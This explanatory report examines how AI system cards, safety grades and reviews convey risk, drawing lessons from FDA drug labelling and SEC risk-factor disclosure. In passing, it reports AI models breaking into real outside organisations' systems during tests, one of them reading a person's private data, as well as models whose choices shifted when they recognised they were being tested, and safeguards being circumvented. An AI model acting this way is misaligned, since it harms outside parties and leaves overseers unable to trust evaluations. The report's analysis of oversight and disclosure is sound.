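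Anthropic also had Claude review the August misalignment chapter, with access to internal messages and documents. The Next Web reports that Claude noted its own conflict of interest, then called the chapter candid and largely faithful. It objected that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. It also disclosed that senior people at the company had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. An AI's review of its own maker's account is a poor substitute for an independent audit, but this one revealed a disagreement that readers could not have seen from the rating of "low" alone.

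Cotra (2026) describes a further problem for reviewers in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but METR has to decide what counts as good evidence before it can say whether Anthropic has provided it.

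### Grades and indexes

A grade fits into a board paper more easily than a review does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes school-style grades in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute is not neutral. In February, Axios reported that it was spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign for AI regulation.

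Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only how much developers disclose. They give a developer one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100, covering matters such as training data, the model's risks and how people use it, so a company that openly described a dangerous model could score well.

Seven companies appear in both December 2025 editions.

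| Company | Safety grade | Transparency score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google | C | 41 |
| xAI | D | 14 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| DeepSeek | D | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− | 26 |

The safety grades and the transparency index both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of the other four. This is some evidence that the ranking is not arbitrary, but the safety panel also gives credit for sharing information, so the two measures are not fully independent. But OpenAI has the same safety grade as Anthropic while disclosing 11 fewer items, and xAI is level with Meta on safety while disclosing less than half as much. The institute did not grade IBM, which scored highest on the transparency index with 95.

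The French non-profit SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D and Google DeepMind a C−. An official could have supported either supplier by choosing which rating to cite.

Graders can disagree even about facts. For the first transparency index, in 2023, two researchers independently scored ten companies on all 100 items, and they disagreed on 148 of the 1,000 decisions. Their agreement rate of 85% sounds high, but two people who guess will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the scorers achieved. Here chance alone would have produced agreement of about 55%:

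(0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.67

Statisticians usually call that substantial agreement, and the researchers settled on a score for each disputed item after discussing it. But they initially gave different answers about one time in seven, even though they only had to judge whether a company had disclosed something. Experts who grade a company's plans for controlling future AI have far more room to disagree.

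An average hides that kind of disagreement. If four of eight experts gave a company a B+ and the other four a D+, it would get a C+, the same as if all eight had chosen C+. An average also hides differences between subjects. Anthropic's C+ combined an A− for sharing information with a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. A hospital might care more about the grade for current harms than about either of these.

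The grades are also for companies, but a buyer chooses a product. A clinic can't learn from OpenAI's C+ whether a small vendor has set up OpenAI's model properly, or whether the model makes mistakes with children's doses. The grades also go out of date, and most of the models these companies sell today came out after the December 2025 grades.

### The case for relying on someone else

Together, the September card and the August risk report run to almost 400 pages. At two minutes a page, a director would need about 13 hours to read both, and would still lack the training to judge much of the evidence. That is a good reason for Delaware law to let directors rely on suitable experts. Without a summary, most of these readers would probably read nothing.

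Intermediaries also do things that a careful reader of the card can't. Anthropic gave Axios an explanation of Model 2 that readers of the report did not have. METR saw material that Anthropic withheld from the public, and had answers to more than two dozen of its own questions when it examined the February report's section on automated research. People who produce indexes apply the same criteria to several companies, while a developer mostly compares its new model with its previous one. These are strong reasons to use METR's reviews and the better journalism, but weaker reasons to use a story that only rewrites another outlet's or an AI digest that nobody has checked.

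A board can use different intermediaries for different purposes. News coverage is good for learning that something has happened. An index can show which suppliers disclose too little to be worth considering. A review by people with access to private evidence is the best guide to whether a developer's conclusion is sound, provided the board reads the reasons as well as the verdict. Those reasons can be short enough to include in a board paper, as METR's reasons for accepting Anthropic's conclusion of "low" would fit in two sentences.

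## What does drug labelling show about conveying uncertainty?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent decades deciding which facts about a useful but dangerous product should come first, and in what words. Researchers have tested many of its choices on readers, sometimes thousands of them. Tables that set a drug's benefits and harms beside figures for a comparison group helped people choose better drugs, and so did a sentence or two about weak evidence. The effects of boxed warnings have been harder to predict. Labels for new cancer drugs also omitted about half of the doubts that the FDA itself considered important.

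### How a prescription label is built

In the United States, the "label" of a prescription drug is a long technical document for doctors, not the sticker on the bottle. The drug company writes it, but can't sell the drug until the FDA approves the wording. eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* sets out the current format, which has 17 numbered sections in a fixed order. Approved uses, doses and warnings come early, and the clinical studies are in section 14. The text must not be promotional in tone, and the company must update it when new information makes it inaccurate or misleading.

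FDA's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (2006) reordered the sections of drug labels and added a summary called "Highlights of Prescribing Information". FDA says in its *Prescribing Information Resources* that the order follows clinical importance.

The Highlights must fit on half a page of small type, not counting any boxed warning. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), they must state that they "do not include all the information" a doctor needs, and any reference to a full section must give its number. They also list recent major changes to the most important sections, with dates, for at least a year. In the full text, a vertical line in the margin marks the new wording. With similar marks, a hospital committee could have quickly found OpenAI's correction to GPT-6 Astra's medical scores.

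The FDA can require a boxed warning for risks that may lead to death or serious injury. The version in the label's Highlights section is limited to 20 lines and has a heading in capitals that includes the word "WARNING".

Some of the rules cover what isn't known about a drug. If nobody knows how it works, the company must say so on the label. Companies often get faster approval by using a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for something patients care about, such as living longer. They must then describe any uncertainty about the expected benefit.

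### What a facts box contains

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, thought these labels gave a poor account of how well drugs work. Their alternative was the drug facts box, a one-page table for a single use of a drug. They took most of the figures from the FDA's reviews, which are public but often run to hundreds of pages.

The table below applies the same logic to a fictional migraine drug. Its makers gave 500 people the drug and 500 a placebo (a dummy pill) for 12 weeks. The added last column makes the uncertainty easier to see.

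| Outcome | With the drug | With placebo | How sure are we? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine days fell by half or more | 42% | 30% | Fairly sure it helps: the true difference is probably 6 to 18 points |
| Nausea | 15% | 9% | Fairly sure it causes some: probably 2 to 10 points more |
| Constipation | 6% | 6% | No sign of an effect, but a difference of 3 points either way is possible |
| Serious liver damage | 0% | 0% | Unsure: up to about 6 in 1,000 users could still suffer it |
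| Still working after a year | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

Without the placebo column, a patient would probably credit the drug for the improvement in all 42% of people who got better on it, although 30% improved on a dummy pill. Of every 100 people who take the drug, about 12 get relief they would not otherwise have had, and about 6 feel sick because of the drug. An advertiser could describe the same result as a 40% better chance of relief, since 42 is 40% more than 30.

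The liver figure comes from the 3/*n* rule, with 500 people on the drug and no cases. A bare "0%" would look like proof of safety. The last row is useful because readers who see "Not tested" know to ask about something they might otherwise never think of.

### Testing the box on readers

*Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009) reports two randomised trials in which Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed people adverts for two drugs, with invented names but real data. Half the people got the usual small print, and half got facts boxes. The figures come from Schwartz and Woloshin's *The Drug Facts Box* (2013) and Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

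| Trial | People | Result | With facts boxes | With small print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 231 | Chose the better drug | 68% | 31% |
| Heartburn | 231 | Knew it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Heart disease | 219 | Knew how much a statin cut the risk of heart attack | 72% | 9% |

In the heart disease trial, 65% of people given the small print overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. The small print contained no figures for benefit, so they had little chance of getting it right. The trials are therefore strong evidence for giving people the numbers, but much weaker evidence that a table is the best way to present them. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, the report of a later trial, raises this objection to most earlier research on fact boxes. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, a German guideline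 on health information could include only two small trials of fact boxes, both favourable, and gave no clear recommendation.

Schwartz and Woloshin were also testing their own invention, and they later founded and held shares in a company called Informulary. But a gap of 37 percentage points in choosing the better drug is too large to dismiss for that reason.

In 2011, *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* tested something closer to the caveats in a system card. The study randomly assigned 2,944 adults across the country to see drug information with or without short explanations of weak evidence. One explanation warned that a drug that improves a surrogate, such as cholesterol, may not improve health. Another warned that the safety of a new drug takes time to establish.

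All participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, only one of which had been shown to prevent heart attacks. Of those given the explanation, 71% chose that drug, compared with 59% of those who weren't. Participants also chose between two equally effective heartburn drugs, one new and one with a longer safety record. The explanation raised the share choosing the older drug from 34% to 53%. A third group, which also got direct advice on which kind of drug to ask for, did no better than the group given only the explanations. Participants seem to have needed the missing fact more than the advice.

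Many participants had started with too much faith in the FDA. About four in ten believed it approves only extremely effective drugs, and a quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

A benchmark score, such as a model's result on HealthBench, is also a surrogate for the outcome a hospital cares about, which is better patient care. The trial suggests that one plain sentence beside the score explaining this would change some readers' decisions. It would not persuade everyone, since 29% of people who read the explanation about surrogates still chose the less proven cholesterol drug.

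### Shorter leaflets and single sentences

Most medicine leaflets have no placebo column, so they list symptoms such as headaches and nausea without showing how many people would have had them anyway. European leaflets also use frequency words such as "common", which readers badly misjudge. In 2018, researchers who had searched 5,644 citations found no earlier research on whether readers can tell which listed symptoms a drug causes. Their randomised survey, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, compared standard leaflets with three alternatives, including versions of the facts box. Readers understood side effects better with the alternatives.

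The Medication Guides that American pharmacies hand out with some drugs focus on serious risks and contain almost nothing about how well the drug works. In 2023 the FDA proposed a standard one-page leaflet for prescription drugs that patients take at home. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, expect such leaflets to accompany all prescription drugs. They also warn that simple wording does not guarantee understanding, because an easy page can still omit the fact that matters.

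*Communication of information about new cancer drugs* (Cherla) reports the most relevant recent experiment. In May 2025, 1,105 American adults read about a woman with advanced lung cancer and saw a table of benefits and risks for a new drug, based on a real one. They said whether they would take the drug in her place. Each then read a short statement about one weakness in the evidence and answered again.

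The share of people likely to take the drug fell from 67% to 57%. The biggest drop, from 68% to 53%, came after people learned that the drug had been shown only to shrink tumours and that its effect on patients' lives was unknown. Learning that the trial had been short made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because people who would otherwise probably die within five years care less about long-term effects.

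Confidence that the drug would work hardly changed, falling from 37% to 35%. That is odd if people changed their minds because they had learned something about the evidence. They may already have been unsure and found a reason to act on their doubt. Some could also have changed their answer just because the researcher, by asking the same question again after a warning, seemed to expect it. Nobody read a neutral statement for comparison, so the study can't rule this out.

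### Boxed warnings

A boxed warning is the strongest warning on a drug label, yet doctors often don't follow it. In *FDA Drug Prescribing Warnings* (2006), Anita Wagner and colleagues examined the records of about 930,000 patients in ten health plans. More than 40% of the patients had received at least one drug with a boxed warning. When the warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, doctors started treatment without one about half the time. Boxed warnings probably have less effect because they appear on so many drugs.

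Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA safety messages, including boxed warnings, in *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (2012). Some messages had quick and strong effects, but many had delayed effects or none. Few researchers had examined whether patients' health improved.

Antidepressants are the most disputed case. FDA staff pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers, and found that about 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. No patients in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004, after more than a year of public warnings and heavy press coverage, the agency ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

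*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (2014), by Christine Lu and colleagues, used records from 11 health plans covering about 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projected level among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults, or about 2 and 4 extra cases per 100,000 people. Suicides did not change. Lu's team concluded that the warnings and the press coverage may have deterred young people from treatment and so led to more suicide attempts.

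Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller replied in the same journal, the *BMJ*, that poisoning with psychiatric drugs is a poor stand-in for suicide attempts and that other national data showed no such rise. Lu's team had used this measure because hospital records often omit whether an injury was deliberate. The 31% figure also depends on a projection that antidepressant use would have kept growing as it had before the warnings, but it might have levelled off anyway.

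In *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the 11 studies with the strongest designs and consistently found fewer diagnoses, less treatment, and more poisonings and suicides. Lu and Soumerai also worked on the earlier paper, so the review isn't an independent check. The fall in treatment now looks well supported, but the link to suicide is much less certain because many other things changed in young people's lives over the same years.

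Nobody can separate the effect of the boxed warning from the effect of the headlines. A parent who hears only that antidepressants "double the risk" doesn't learn that this means 2 extra cases in 100, or that leaving depression untreated is also dangerous. In 2007 the FDA added a statement to the boxed warning that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

A prominent warning can also turn out to be wrong. In 2009 the FDA added a boxed warning to the label of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of severe psychiatric reactions. A trial with more than 8,000 smokers later found no significant increase in such reactions, and the FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016. For seven years, the warning may have discouraged people from taking the drug when smoking was a much greater danger to them.

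A laboratory that put its worst findings in a box on the system card could have similar problems. Some buyers might reject a product over a finding irrelevant to their use, and others might ignore the box if it appeared on every card.

### Doubts that never reach the label

In *Lost in Transmission* (2009), a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Schwartz and Woloshin compared drug labels with the FDA's internal reviews. One of their examples was Zometa, which treats dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients. Its label warned that an unapproved double dose damages the kidneys, but did not mention that 33% of patients on the higher dose had died in the trials, compared with 19% on the approved dose.

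Another example was the sleeping pill Rozerem, whose label included none of the following findings. After trials with about 3,500 patients, the leader of the FDA's review team wrote that the drug's effect was "of marginal clinical significance". International Business Times' *Key information missing from U.S. drug labels* reports that older adults took 31 minutes to fall asleep with Rozerem and 38 with a placebo, and that volunteers didn't feel they had slept better.

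The companies disagreed with the article. Hohneker, Ericson and colleagues (2010), in *FDA Drug Information That Never Reaches Clinicians*, complained of "several misleading statements" about Zometa. Sepracor, which made one of the sleeping pills in the article, replied that doctors could always ask it for more information. That is true, but doctors would first have to know that something was missing.

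The FDA had reasons for some of the gaps. Schwartz and Woloshin quote its advice to companies to give "less detail" when a result doesn't translate easily into ordinary practice, such as a change in a depression score. The agency worried that such scores depend on who was in the trial and where it took place. As a result, the label for Abilify, as an extra treatment for depression, stated only that the drug was "superior to placebo" on a rating scale. The facts box shows an average advantage of 3 points out of 60, and that 21% more patients developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. A doctor could reasonably decide either way with those figures, but the word "superior" doesn't give enough information to decide.

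A newer study suggests that the problem is widespread. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *New cancer drug approvals*, looked at the 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2022. They found 213 uncertainties about the trials in the agency's reviews. The FDA had treated about half of these as important to its decisions.

| Uncertainties in FDA reviews | Number | Number on the label | Share |
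|---|---|---|---|
| Important to the decision | 107 | 51 | 48% |
| Other | 106 | 5 | 5% |
| All | 213 | 56 | 26% |

A label that repeated every minor doubt would be unreadable, so the low overall share is less worrying than it looks. Companies and the FDA clearly favoured the more important doubts, but they still left out 56 that had mattered to the approval.

Caffrey (2025) misreported this finding in *Many Uncertainties With New Cancer Drugs Don't Make it to FDA Label*, writing that labels left out 26% of the uncertainties when they left out 74%. The correct counts appear further down in the same article. Chatbots did worse than the labels in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025). Four now-obsolete models passed on an average of 8% of reviewers' doubts when asked how well a drug worked, and 16% when asked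 directly what was uncertain.

These omissions matter because other publishers copy the label into the reference works doctors use. Wang and colleagues cite surveys in which doctors overestimated the strength of the evidence the FDA requires. If a label leaves out a reviewer's doubt, a doctor will probably assume the reviewer had none.

### When readers fail, the company rewrites the label

People who buy drugs without a prescription need a label they can understand without a doctor's help. The FDA therefore normally expects a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter to run a label comprehension study. Its 2010 guidance describes the method.

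The company first lists what a buyer must understand, such as who should not take the drug and when to stop. It then sets a target for the share of people who must understand each point, with higher targets where a mistake would do more harm. Researchers recruit people who might buy the drug, including enough people with poor reading skills. Participants keep the label in front of them while they answer questions about invented cases, such as whether a man who takes a blood thinner could use the product. If too few answer correctly, the company changes the wording and tests it again.

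Suppose the target is 85% and 400 people take part. About 355 of them (89%) would have to answer correctly for the company to show that the true rate, and not just the rate in its sample, is above 85%.

The FDA wanted companies to sell naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, without a prescription, so it wrote a model label itself and had researchers test it on more than 700 people. In 2019 the agency announced that people had understood the label well, and it offered the label to manufacturers. It approved the first over-the-counter naloxone spray in 2023.

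People can understand a label and still choose badly, so the FDA may also ask for a study of whether they correctly decide if a drug is right for them. Merck repeatedly failed to get permission to sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription. The agency's advisers voted against it in 2005 and 2007, largely because too many people chose the drug when, according to the label, they shouldn't take it.

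Laboratories could use this method on system cards almost unchanged. They would need a list of essential points, a few hundred readers and a willingness to rewrite the cards. Wang and colleagues note that such testing can be as simple as an online survey that randomly assigns people to different formats. A laboratory could find out within weeks whether directors think "low" catastrophic risk means a reliable product.

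### How far is a model like a drug?

A tablet made next year will contain the same compound as one made today, so a trial result stays relevant for a long time. An AI product can change within weeks, so results for a model need both a date and an expiry condition, such as "until the supplier changes the version or the filters". Drug labels also list recent major changes. A similar list would be even more useful on a system card, and suppliers could add one without a regulator requiring it.

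A drug also has a list of approved uses, and each facts box covers one of them. A frontier model has no such list, so a laboratory can't fill in one box for the whole model. A vendor can fill one in for a note-writing tool, much as Duke did with its model facts label for a sepsis tool, and a hospital can do the same for its own clinics. Roughly one American prescription in five is for a use the FDA hasn't approved, but the doctor can still look up which uses were tested.

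The "without" column is harder to fill in for AI, but possible. AI laboratories usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which is like testing a drug only against last year's version. A hospital wants to compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't. It could give the tool to a random half of its clinics for a month and count serious mistakes in the notes from both halves.

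No such comparison exists for catastrophes, because nobody can run a control group for the end of civilisation and neither rate would be known. A drug label's list of situations in which nobody should use the drug must also cover "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities", a rule that would exclude much of Anthropic's risk report. Drug labelling is therefore a good guide to presenting error rates but a poor one to presenting the risks that take up most of a system card. System cards can still use a standard table that leaves gaps visible, which Wang and colleagues suggest could even strengthen readers' trust in the source. For example, the entry "Chance of catastrophe: no measured rate, company's judgement only" is harder to misread than "low", though less comforting.

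The best drug trials also hide from patients and doctors who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, so expectations affect both groups equally. AI testers have no equivalent way to correct for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A warning about it therefore has to appear beside the result, like the explanation of surrogates in the 2011 trial.

Evidence for drugs is also weaker than this comparison suggests, and regulators don't always use their power to demand better. According to Wang and colleagues, the share of approvals supported by at least two main trials fell from over 80% in the mid-1990s to about 50% two decades later. Over the same period, the share of approvals based only on trials with no comparison group rose from about 4% to 17%. About a quarter of the cancer uses that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020 later turned out not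 to work.

The remaining difference is that a regulator has power over a drug label's text. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but no official approves a system card before a laboratory publishes it. Approval alone would not be enough, since the FDA approved every one of the cancer labels that left out important doubts. The FDA may have helped more by publishing its reviews. Cherla and colleagues could count the missing doubts only because FDA staff had recorded them in those reviews. Nobody can do the same count for a system card, because the laboratory's internal record is private. A laboratory could partly fix this by asking METR, or another reviewer with access to the private evidence, to list its main doubts, and printing the list unedited at the front of the card.

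## What do financial risk factors show about conveying uncertainty?

American companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong, in warnings known as risk factors. These now often fill dozens of pages, and few people read them through. Researchers have still found useful information in them, mostly in specific passages and in wording that a company has changed since its last report. Courts have also dealt with companies that described something as a possibility after it had happened, a fault that matters for system cards too. In October 2026 Anthropic published its own risk factors, which cover many of the same dangers as its system cards.

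### What companies must write, and why they write so much

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, requires companies to disclose risk factors in a prospectus, the document they give investors before selling them shares. Since 2005 it has also required them in most annual reports. Under its rule, Item 105, a company must disclose the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, where "material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company must write in plain English, give each risk a heading and, in the wording on FindLaw, "concisely explain" how it affects the company or its shares. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that would apply to any company. According to the text in the National Law Review, a company that includes them anyway must put them last, under the caption "General Risk Factors".

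Suppose a maker of hospital pumps writes, "We depend on suppliers, and disruption could harm our business." That is boilerplate almost any manufacturer could print. If it wrote instead, "One factory makes all our motors, and we hold six weeks' stock," an investor would know what to worry about and what to ask.

Companies have strong legal reasons to include too much in their risk factors. Investors can sue over a foreseeable problem that a company left out, but nobody is likely to sue over an unnecessary warning. Harvard Magazine (2019) points out that the risk of being sued over omissions encourages companies to mention "even the tiniest details".

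The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies another reason to list many warnings. A company that forecasts 20% growth and achieves 5% can usually avoid liability if it labelled the forecast as forward-looking and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. Judges decide only afterwards whether the warnings were good enough, so lawyers tend to include every warning they can think of. The law does not protect forecasts made in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, but a similar doctrine developed by courts may.

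Fear of lawsuits can make risk disclosures clearer as well as longer. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied risk factors in annual reports before and after the SEC made them compulsory. Before the rule, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. The other companies caught up after it took effect.

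The median annual report still roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, according to *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017). Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence used software to sort the reports' text into 150 topics and found that three of them, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all of the growth. The reports also became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* gives a much larger increase, more than sixfold between 1995 and 2014, though the two papers may measure length differently.

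### The two-page summary

In August 2020 the SEC tried to make risk factors shorter and more useful. According to the law firm Jones Day (2020), the SEC changed what companies must disclose from the "most significant" factors to "material" ones. It also required companies whose risk factors exceed 15 pages to include a summary of no more than two pages near the front, written as short bulleted or numbered statements.

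The SEC hoped that companies would shorten their lists of risks to avoid writing a summary. But a company can instead keep every warning and add a two-page summary, which is legally safer. Deloitte and the University of Southern California reviewed early filings under the new rule and gave their conclusion in the title, *Many Companies Struggle to Adopt Spirit of Amended SEC Risk Disclosure Rules* (2021).

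There is little evidence on whether the summaries help readers. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes a study comparing the SEC's summary with a design that links each risk to the figures it affects in the accounts, and those figures back to the risk. The second design would suit a system card. A reader who saw a low rate of harmful answers could click on the figure and find that the laboratory had tested the model with extra filters.

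An older experiment gives some reason for pessimism. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2011), John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian tested the SEC's new short prospectus for mutual funds on 186 Harvard employees. Some received the full prospectuses and others the short ones, and they were paid according to how their chosen funds performed. The short version had no detectable effect on their choices, though it could save them time.

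Many of the funds charged an upfront fee. An investor has little chance of earning back a 5% fee in one month, but even participants who had to invest for only that long did not avoid the fees. They may not have noticed the fees or understood how much they mattered. Drug facts boxes did change people's choices, perhaps because readers could compare two drugs' results directly. A short summary of a system card could fail as the fund prospectus did if it mentions a caveat without explaining how it affects the result.

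### Do risk factors carry information?

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), by John Campbell and colleagues, found that riskier companies disclosed more and gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced, so their risk factors were not pure boilerplate. The study counted words associated with five kinds of risk, including financial, legal and tax risk, in annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years in which risk factors were required. It then compared the counts with other measures of each company's situation. Investors also seemed to use the information, because share values and the size of share price movements reflected the disclosures.

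Those results may not apply to more recent filings. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019), by Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang, examined warnings about difficulty in raising money. Markets responded to unexpected warnings of this kind before and during the 2008 financial crisis, but much less afterwards. One would expect this if companies had begun to include the warning whether or not they were in trouble.

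Specific wording seems to remain more useful. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu scored the specificity of risk sections by using software to count names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, percentages and sums of money, then dividing the total by the section's length. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with higher scores, and analysts appeared better able to judge how risky those companies were. The measure is crude because an irrelevant date counts as much as an important one. Companies that write specifically may also differ in other ways. Still, a director could apply the same idea to a vendor's paperwork by underlining every number, name and date. If a page on limitations has nothing underlined, it probably contains little the board can act on.

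In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared the text of companies' quarterly and annual reports with their earlier ones, using filings from 1995 to 2014. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot. The best version of the strategy earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk and return would predict, or over 22% a year. LeCompte, in *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, puts the gap in an earlier draft of the paper at 0.18% to 0.55% a month, or roughly 2% to 7% a year.

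Changes to the risk factors were among the most informative changes in annual reports. Companies usually start from last year's text, so someone has to decide to alter a sentence, often because something has gone wrong. In its February 2010 annual report, the medical company Baxter changed its account of regulatory trouble with an infusion pump. Its share price barely reacted at first, but fell sharply that spring, around the time the FDA ordered Baxter to recall the pumps.

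Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Share prices did not react when companies filed the changed text, but fell when the bad news came out. The warnings were therefore informative, and investors had mostly missed them despite having money at stake. This suggests that publishing a caveat is not enough.

A hospital or board can compare system cards in the same way, but a change in a card is a weaker signal. Laboratories rewrite whole chapters because the model and the tests are new, so a software comparison would mark most of the document as changed. Comparing the few sentences that recur, such as overall ratings, makes more sense. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" risk of catastrophic misalignment is the kind of edit that Lazy Prices suggests a reader should look into.

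### Warning of something that has already happened

"A data breach could harm our business" is true of a company that has never had a breach and of one that has recently had several. A reader can't use the sentence to tell the two companies apart, and may reasonably assume that no breach has occurred.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data to outside developers for about three years. According to shareholders who later sued, managers received an internal memo warning that revealing the fault would attract regulators' attention, and chose not to. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described security failures as things that could happen. The Wall Street Journal reported the fault that October.

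In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the main claims about those reports to proceed. It held that describing risks only as things that could happen can mislead investors if some of them may already "have come to fruition". Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Facebook learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users, but it continued to tell investors that outsiders *could* misuse such data. In 2019 it paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had presented the risk as hypothetical. In a separate shareholder suit, Facebook argued that it had warned about damage to its business, which had not yet happened. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2023 and let part of the suit continue. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's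 appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

Other judges have been more sympathetic to companies. In a 2015 case about the restaurant group Yum! Brands, an appeals panel in another region reasoned that risk factors are about the future, so investors are unlikely to read them as describing the present. This argument has some merit, since a company can't attach its full history to every warning. But the argument is weak when the company knows that the event it warns about has already happened, because it could tell investors so in one sentence.

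System cards are less prone to this fault because they mostly report test results, which are written in the past tense. Their weak point is the summary. In the opening pages of its September card, Anthropic attributes its higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". A hospital trustee could read that without realising that Anthropic's own models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic could have written, in as few words, "In tests, our models broke into three outside organisations' systems."

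The fault is more common in the material around a card. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its help pages for customers. The page on age limits describes systems for detecting users under 18, and a parent would probably conclude that they work, but in the prospectus Anthropic tells investors that minors have got through. When a vendor writes that something "may" or "could" happen, a buyer can apply the courts' reasoning and ask whether it has already happened, and how often.

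### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 prospectus with the SEC on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, which is more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public and would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute. The IPO scholar Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length alone therefore doesn't mean Anthropic is unusually dangerous or frank.

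The table compares Anthropic's prospectus with its system cards. The prospectus wording comes from Mills's *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

| Risk | Prospectus | System cards |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | The best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help attackers | Fable 5.1 summary: the model has CB-1 abilities. Opus 5.5: Anthropic treats it as having them |
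| Safeguards failing | People "have been" able to get around them and may again | No evidence of a jailbreak of the worst kind for Fable 5.1 |
| Models acting against human intentions | They could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | The risk of catastrophic harm is "low rather than very low" |
| Break-ins during tests | Four models entered real outside systems, and one read a person's private information | Fable 5.1 summary: "recent incident disclosures" |
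| Measuring alignment | The company's ability to do this "may decline" | Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts |

On weapons, Anthropic is blunter with investors than it was with readers of the Opus 5.5 card. The card's "treat as having" leaves open whether the model has the ability, while the risk factor's "have demonstrated" appears to settle it. The evidence need not have changed between the two documents. A company is in more legal danger if it understates a risk to investors, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer the firmer wording. But Anthropic still hedges in the same sentence, writing that these abilities "could" provide help. To find out how much help, a reader has to go back to the test scores and specialists' ratings in the card.

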